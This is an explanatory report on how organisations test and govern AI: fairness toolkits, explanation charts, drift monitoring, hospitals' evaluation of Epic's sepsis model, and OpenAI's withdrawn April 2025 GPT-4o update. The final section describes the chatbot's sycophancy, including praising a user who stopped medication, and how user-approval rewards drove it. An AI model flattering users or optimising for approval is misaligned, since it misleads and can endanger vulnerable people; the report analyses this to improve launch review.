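### Deleting the sensitive column

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use data from Portuguese secondary schools to build a model that would decide which students needed extra tutoring. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. One said, "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it".

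Leaving out people's sex is meant to stop a model from discriminating by it, but other columns may carry the same information. If boys and girls at a school tend to choose different subjects, the model can use subject choice as a stand-in, or *proxy*, for sex and reproduce much of the old pattern. None of the seven checked for proxies.

Removing the column can also create a new error. Suppose girls with middling grades in the autumn usually catch up by summer, and boys with the same grades usually don't. A model given each student's sex can learn this. Without that information, it will apply an average rule to everyone, offering tutoring to girls who don't need it and missing boys who do. If the analyst has deleted the column from the file, nobody can make a table like the hospital's to find the mistake.

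Participants also changed the task to suit the software. Of the seven who had set out to predict a number, such as a student's final grade, five switched to predicting a category after noticing that the toolkits supported this better. Most copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute implied.

These people were working alone on an unfamiliar problem in an hour-long interview, and several said they would consult teachers or lawyers in a real project. A colleague might well have caught the errors. But in Deng and colleagues' survey of practitioners for the same study, 14 of the 24 who answered said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

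### Trusting the chart

Explanation tools are meant to show why a model made a prediction. A widely used one, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the person's characteristics. If the average predicted risk of readmission is 20% and the model predicts 35% for one patient, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 15 points to age and 3 to earlier admissions. The results usually appear as a row of coloured bars.

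The bars describe how the model calculates risk. They don't show that age causes readmission or that the recorded age is correct. Suppose the hospital's software enters 99 whenever a clerk leaves the age blank, which happens mostly during night-time emergencies. The chart will show that an age of 99 sharply raises the predicted risk. A data scientist may accept this because very old people often return to hospital, although the model has learned to recognise a blank field.

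In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used SHAP and another explanation tool. According to Deng and colleagues' review, participants trusted charts they did not fully understand and found reasons to excuse the model's suspicious behaviour.

A later experiment provides stronger evidence because it compared people who had such tools with people who did not. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The experiment had 119 participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They explain the result by *bounded rationality*, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, so a plausible chart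 gives them a reason to stop looking.

### What gets lost between departments

A sound test result still has to reach someone who can act on it. The review found that technical staff are often not trained to present fairness tests or explanation charts to managers, designers and compliance officers. People with backgrounds in law, ethics and design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow.

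In the hospital example, the data scientist might report an equal opportunity difference of 0.4. The compliance officer wants to know whether this breaks discrimination law, which the number alone can't settle. The officer says company policy requires the model to be fair, and the data scientist asks by which measure. The product manager, who has promised the model for next month, asks how long a fix would take. Product managers in several workshops admitted underestimating the resources that fairness testing needs. Each question is reasonable, but answering it requires knowledge that a colleague has.

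Many researchers recommend shared formats, such as dashboards, templates and plain-language reports. Participants in Deng and colleagues' 2022 study liked Fairlearn's dashboard for this reason and thought it would help them win over managers, though Fairlearn's developers have since stopped working on the dashboard. One participant was uneasy about the toolkit but relaxed when the dashboard appeared. The experiment with explanation charts gives some reason for concern about that reaction. Besides showing a chart, a shared report probably needs to state in words what the test measured, who an error would harm and what decision is due.

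Generative AI makes these conversations harder. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled to define a fair output for these systems, since a chatbot can write almost anything, while a readmission model gives one of two answers. Designers and policy staff also found generative systems more opaque than older ones.

### Why the product usually wins

More than 120 papers also report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Responsible AI teams are understaffed, and managers assign engineers to the main product first. Those who remain must fit their tests into the product team's schedule, so their checks are often superficial. Senior managers resist tests that would cost money or delay a launch. Many team members describe burnout, and some of their colleagues choose other work because it has more resources. Start-ups are under even more pressure,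 since they may run out of money before anyone complains about bias. Rao and colleagues also list incentives and staffing among the obstacles to monitoring.

These accounts come mostly from employees, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have paid too little attention to executives, lawyers and purchasing staff. An executive might reply that every team thinks it is understaffed, or that a particular delay was not justified. Still, employees in many countries and kinds of company have made much the same complaint since 2019, and they describe specific consequences, such as shallow tests, that are harder to dismiss than a general feeling of neglect.

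Lack of authority makes the shortage worse. Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study said they could point out a possible harm, but that whoever had requested the model made the final decision on deploying it. Few could describe a clear division of responsibility. Some thought developers should answer for harms because they knew the system best, while others pointed to managers or an ethics committee. Several did the work as volunteers.

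### Remedies, and where researchers disagree

Almost everyone recommends training. Some researchers want universities to add ethics and communication to technical degrees, and others emphasise learning on the job through mentors, internal courses and groups where colleagues share problems. The toolkit research gives some support to learning from other people. In Balayn and colleagues' study, half of those who had learned about fairness measures mainly from code looked at all the measures without considering what they meant. All ten who had learned through contact with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged the measures in light of the specific application. But people who seek out such contact may be more thoughtful to begin with.

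Another common proposal is to fit tools to particular industries and tasks. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose checklists and toolkits can lack the detail people need to use them. Of the 161 papers, 19 proposed something more specific. One team worked with ten practitioners to design a tool that helps developers spot possible harms while prototyping with a language model. Such tools suit the people who helped design them, but the collection includes only two controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on whether the tools make the finished systems safer.

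Researchers disagree about how easy the tools should be to use. Many want tools that require less time and expertise, because busy teams will otherwise ignore them. Balayn and colleagues worry that people will treat the tools as a box-ticking exercise, and suggest warnings, attention checks or training before use, although they note that practitioners don't always heed the warnings already in Fairlearn. Both concerns seem justified. It would make sense to automate the calculations but have somebody choose the measure and explain that choice in writing.

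Researchers also disagree about using profit to argue for responsible AI. Practitioners often persuade managers by arguing that it protects the company's reputation and avoids legal costs, and some business scholars want this argument at the centre of company strategy. Other researchers report that companies persuaded this way adopt fairness tools for publicity, or only where ethical behaviour is profitable. Specific requests from customers may work better. In two studies, work on explaining models gained support once customers visibly asked for it. A customer who wants to know why a model rejected an application is also likely to notice a useless explanation.

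Regulation gives managers another reason to pay for safety work, sometimes before a law takes effect. But Deng and colleagues warn of *symbolic compliance*, in which a company sets up the required committees and documents without changing what it builds. Rewarding individuals carries a similar risk. Performance targets have kept some employees working on documentation they would otherwise drop, but if the target is a number of completed forms, employees will mostly just fill in forms.

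### Monitoring in research and in production

Available tools also go unused after a model is launched. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on machine-learning operations, the engineering work of releasing models and keeping them running. The review found many technical proposals. Many systems detect drift by comparing new data with the data used in testing. One method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the hospital's patients were under 50 in the test data and 45% are now, the largest gap is at least 0.15. The monitor raises an alert if the gap exceeds a chosen limit. One prototype for catching phishing detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second.

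Far fewer of the 44 studies followed such a system through long use in a real organisation. Two of them looked for evidence of everyday practice in public code. An analysis of 53,925 open-source projects found that developers adopted simple tools for recording experiments much more often than tools for monitoring drift or checking a model after release. Developers benefit from the simple tools the same day, but they may have to rebuild part of the system to add monitoring. The other analysis covered 85 projects that already used software for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their logs mostly recorded training results and technical performance, and rarely any fairness or privacy measures, so they would be of little help to someone investigating a complaint about bias a year later.

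Both analyses examined what people had done, so they are a useful check on the interviews. But many open-source projects are never put into service and don't need monitoring, and companies' private systems may be better equipped. The contrast with research also partly reflects the reviewers' rules, which limited the selection to papers offering a practical mechanism or method. Those rules were hard to apply. When two reviewers independently judged the full papers, their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of 44 papers.

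Even when companies install monitors, people may stop paying attention to them. Nirujan and colleagues describe poorly adjusted systems that produce many alarms with little indication of which ones matter, until engineers ignore them or switch them off. A drift alert shows that the data have changed, but not why. The hospital may be treating younger patients, or a new admission form may be recording ages wrongly. Only the first calls for retraining the model. Different teams also tend to monitor separate parts of a system. The data engineers might know about the new form and the model's developers about the strange ages, but nurses will keep visiting the wrong patients unless someone is responsible for connecting the two.

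## Hospitals and a purchased sepsis model: testing a system where it is used

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before any outside researchers published a test of it. The model comes with Epic Systems' patient-record software and warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail. About a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis, according to Malcom's University of Michigan news article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops.

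### How the alert works

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how it ran at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. Every 20 minutes, the software used the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of data by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic had set the weights using records from three other health organisations.

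Each hospital decides what score triggers an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. A lower threshold catches more cases but sends staff to more patients who don't have sepsis. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how many false alarms staff have time to check, which varies between hospitals.

### The Michigan test

Michigan already had a licence for the model when Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher there, became chair of a committee overseeing the health system's use of machine learning. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Singh became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. He, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June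 2021. At a threshold of 6, their figures work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff who checked each flagged patient once, at the first alert, would have examined about eight patients for every case. Staff who responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, would have needed 109 checks per case.

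Doctors were also already treating many of the 843 patients the model had flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got antibiotics in time and roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, gives this share as 7%, but that is 183 as a percentage of all sepsis cases.

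The researchers also measured *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that the figure was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and other data from the company. At Michigan it was 0.63.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. Singh told Malcom that Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria instead. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

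Timing matters because the original model counted antibiotics among its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may rise, and a careless test will count that as a prediction. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. Discrimination was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating it. Some of the drop may be because there is less data on a patient that early in a stay, but hospitals wanted the model for early warnings.

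### Epic's reply

Epic argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team trying to check as many patients as possible, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

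The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan had adopted 6 for its own alerts, and 6 is within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases and very likely more. The 0.63 would not have changed, because it measures discrimination across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better argument, although staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. A hospital might accept that if the alert led to earlier treatment.

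In an article for AJMC, a managed-care journal, one hospital team describes randomly assigning about 600 emergency patients to standard care, either alone or with Epic's sepsis warning system, which notified pharmacists. Patients whose care included the system got antibiotics sooner, and after five months the team thought it would be unethical to withhold it from anyone. The team was describing its own project, and it gives much of the credit to careful planning of who would respond to an alert and how. Still, the result suggests that a mediocre score can be useful if someone is ready to act on it.

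Epic and its critics agreed that predictive models need local testing. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), published a week after the study, says that predictive models "require analysis and tuning to work properly in your clinical context". Epic had already built a tool that let each customer measure how well the model performed on its own patients.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It replaced its definition of sepsis with an international consensus definition. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for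 faulty alarms*.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own records. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
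|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and on every measure, and the results support Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's nurses would get many more alerts with Michigan's 14.

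The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, the 60% applies to only 70% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases. The number of patients excluded depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works, which Epic can't change by improving the model.

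On the same patients, the original model's discrimination had also varied, from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four hospital systems. An earlier study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan treats many such patients, so its 2021 result probably understated the model's performance at some other hospitals.

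Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives, and because every site had tuned it, their results don't apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. The results may also be partly circular, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study counted as evidence of suspected infection. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small.

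By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias.

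Most hospitals probably check at least some of their models for bias, although news reports took the 44% figure in *Health Affairs* to mean that most never do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, gives national hospital survey results that closely match Nong and colleagues' figures for 2023. In that year, 44% of hospitals had checked *all or most* of their models for bias, and 73% had checked at least a few. The *Health Affairs* figure is almost certainly the stricter count.

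The 2024 survey is the most recent.

| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | All or most models | At least a few models |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy on local data | 71% | 82% |
| Checked for bias on local data | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 79% |

Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy, and 21% when asked about bias, so very few said that they had checked nothing. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, doctors on the wards are unlikely to know either.

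These figures are much higher than those from the general company surveys, perhaps because hospitals already measure the quality of their care. They may also be too high. About half of those invited took part, and the questionnaire set no minimum for what counted as an evaluation, so someone who had looked at a vendor's dashboard once could have answered yes.

Independent hospitals test their models much less than hospitals in larger systems do. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of system hospitals. For bias, the shares were 31% and 62%. The independents' share for accuracy had not improved since 2023, when it was 44%. Nong and colleagues also found more testing at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a system or built their own models. Hospitals that can build a model already employ people who can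 test one, but the hospitals that rely most on a vendor's claims are often the least able to check them.

### What a local test requires

A hospital can test a model before launch by running it silently, so that the software calculates scores but staff don't see them. Analysts later compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

Hospitals first need reliable outcome data, which means deciding who had sepsis. Billing codes are easy to collect but inaccurate. The accepted standard is for doctors to read each patient's notes, but this is slow. Wong and colleagues used automatic rules based on organ function, cultures and antibiotics, which miss septic patients whom nobody treated. The definition a hospital chooses can change its conclusion about a model. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi tested a locally trained sepsis model and found that its accuracy and how far in advance it warned varied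 considerably with the definition.

The analysts also need enough statistical skill to exclude scores that came too late, and to recognise when they have too few cases. A small hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3.5% has 35 cases a year. If the model catches 21 of them, its measured success rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 76%. Four years of records would halve that range, though the vendor might have changed the model during that time.

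Responding to alerts takes far more staff time than analysing them. In the 2026 study, Michigan's threshold of 14 would have flagged around 50 patients a day. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each patient, the checks would take more than eight hours a day, not counting repeat alerts. Hospitals can suppress repeats for a few hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

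Finally, somebody must have the authority to change the threshold or switch the model off. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The hospital could do this without first finding out whether the pandemic had made the model less accurate, a case of drift, or the alerts were accurate but too numerous for an overstretched staff.

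Giving up a model permanently is harder. Michigan went back to using the original version for live alerts and kept it until late 2024, when it installed the new one, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. It may have had no better alternative ready. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a model before launch, while they can still easily do without it.

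### Who should do the testing

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to settle in the contract who will monitor the tool, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

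Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, doubt that many hospitals can afford this. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, but courts may consult it when deciding whether a hospital was negligent, so a small hospital that can't comply faces legal risk. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. Hospitals rely on state licensing to establish that a doctor is competent, but AI has no equivalent. The Food and Drug Administration concentrates its enforcement on automated tools that work without a physician, although in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. The coalition has proposed a network of private testing laboratories, but the Trump administration opposes the idea,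 and critics fear it would entrench the largest vendors.

Judging by the sepsis model, testing could be divided between a national laboratory and individual hospitals. The laboratory could have found once, for every hospital, that the original model used antibiotics as an input and that Epic had relied on billing codes. Hospitals would still have had to choose their own alert thresholds, which ranged from 14 to 37 across only four health systems, and decide who should answer the alerts. This division would leave small hospitals with some testing to do, but much less than if each did all of it alone.

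For now, the new schemes assess hospitals rather than products, just as ISO/IEC 42001 assesses companies. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026 that covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first network to earn it. In December, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for radiology departments, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The Joint Commission says it designed its certification to suit small rural clinics as well as large systems, but a large network with its own analysts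 will find it much easier to earn.

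## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update: how a launch decision went wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly. Their warning, like the Michigan nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts, came without numbers. The measurements looked good, so OpenAI launched the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had begun to praise almost anything users wrote.

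Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April (date from VentureBeat, 2025) and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added employees' recollections.

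### How the training changed

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

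OpenAI has not published the reward weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. One change raises approval's share to 25%, and the candid answer still wins, by 0.73 to 0.68. A second change of the same size raises the share to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen the candid answer win.

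### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Experienced staff also tried the update by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

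| Evidence before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferred answers, patterns of use | Favourable |
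| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | – | None existed |

Accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If these employees are right, the people deciding on the launch could have learned what was wrong by asking the team.

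Another sign had come earlier, in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

OpenAI described the decision as whether subjective concerns alone justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

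The trial was weak evidence against the testers' concern. OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval, then measured whether users approved. Both a better model and a more flattering one would have done well on that measure. The offline tests didn't measure flattery closely enough to settle the matter either. The testers' warning therefore conflicted with the general impression that the update was good, but with hardly any measurement of the behaviour that worried them.

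### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

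OpenAI rolled back the update quickly, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. This was GG, the late-March version, which became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

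Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. HH was live for less than a week and probably accounts for few of them, so withdrawing it seems to have dealt with only the most conspicuous part of the problem.

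### A faulty reward or a faulty decision?

When teams at OpenAI examined HH after the launch, their technical diagnosis was that engineers had given users' approval too much weight. This explains why ChatGPT became so flattering, why changes that looked harmless separately did damage together, and why better instructions could only partly help. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

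The new thumbs-up reward can't be the whole technical explanation, because GG was already too flattering before OpenAI added it. In passages quoted by ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers that ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

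An organisational analysis starts with the launch decision, because training often produces flawed candidates and reviews are meant to stop them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. By then, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company. HH, the candidate update, did well on that measure, while the expert testers had no figures to support their judgement.

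This reading also explains why OpenAI did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of this work part of the launch review. The same reading explains the choice of GG, because OpenAI could measure the improvements in maths and coding but not yet the remaining flattery.

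Even an unreliable warning from testers would have justified spending a few days finding out what they meant. Still, the decision to launch may have looked more reasonable in April than it does now. People often dislike a change of tone, and if testers feel that every update is slightly off, their concerns do little to identify a bad one. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised concerns about updates that turned out well.

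Georgetown Law points to other organisational causes, including departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a reported cut in the time and resources for safety testing that month. These may have affected the company's priorities, but more testers or longer tests would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the existing testers noticed the problem in time.

The technical explanation better accounts for the model's behaviour, while the organisational explanation better accounts for its release and matters more for future launches. Correcting the reward might prevent the same kind of flattery, but the next fault that nobody has a test for could still get through the same review.

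### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as problems with deception, reliability or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

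OpenAI did later run the sycophancy tests, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports the results. The new main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. This is a direct way to reduce flattery, but it may teach a model to flatter in ways the scoring misses, much as the earlier reward taught GPT-4o to give answers that earned thumbs-up ratings.

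In October 2025 OpenAI published new safety tests, covering emotional reliance and mental health, for an incremental update to GPT-5. That was a clear improvement on April, when OpenAI had said little in its release notes.

Evidence on blocking launches is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. Monitoring alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI introduced these safeguards because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy, so they do not show whether excessive flattery alone would now stop a launch.

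The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Such signals can be useful, since a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong, but they also contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update in April.

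After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI brought the older model back because some paying users asked for it. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o partly because the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

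Outsiders can't easily tell whether newer models flatter users less in ordinary use. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported in September 2026 that some users found the sycophancy as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests, too few to settle the question, suggested otherwise. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots, notes that little is known about how they behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few reports by the developers. The best available figures, which come from OpenAI, show a large reduction since GPT-4o.

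In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused users' trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.

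### Preparing a launch that someone can stop

An organisation can avoid much of this trouble by writing down its launch criteria before it sees the results. OpenAI already had one criterion in its Model Spec, that the model should not be sycophantic. A launch checklist based on the Model Spec would have shown that the sycophancy result was missing, and someone would have had to supply it or explain why not.

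The criteria should also cover warnings that aren't backed by numbers. Reviewers can first check whether any of the favourable results measured the behaviour the warning describes. If none did, they can often build a rough test quickly. For GPT-4o, staff could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes something foolish, then had people rate both versions' replies without knowing which version produced each one. If the old version had praised 10% of the ideas and the new one 30%, the difference would have been about five times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance.

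Some warnings can't be tested even roughly, so the decision depends on how the harm from a bad launch compares with the harm from a delay. If a bad launch would do twenty times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week is long enough to find the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the testers are right exceeds 5%.

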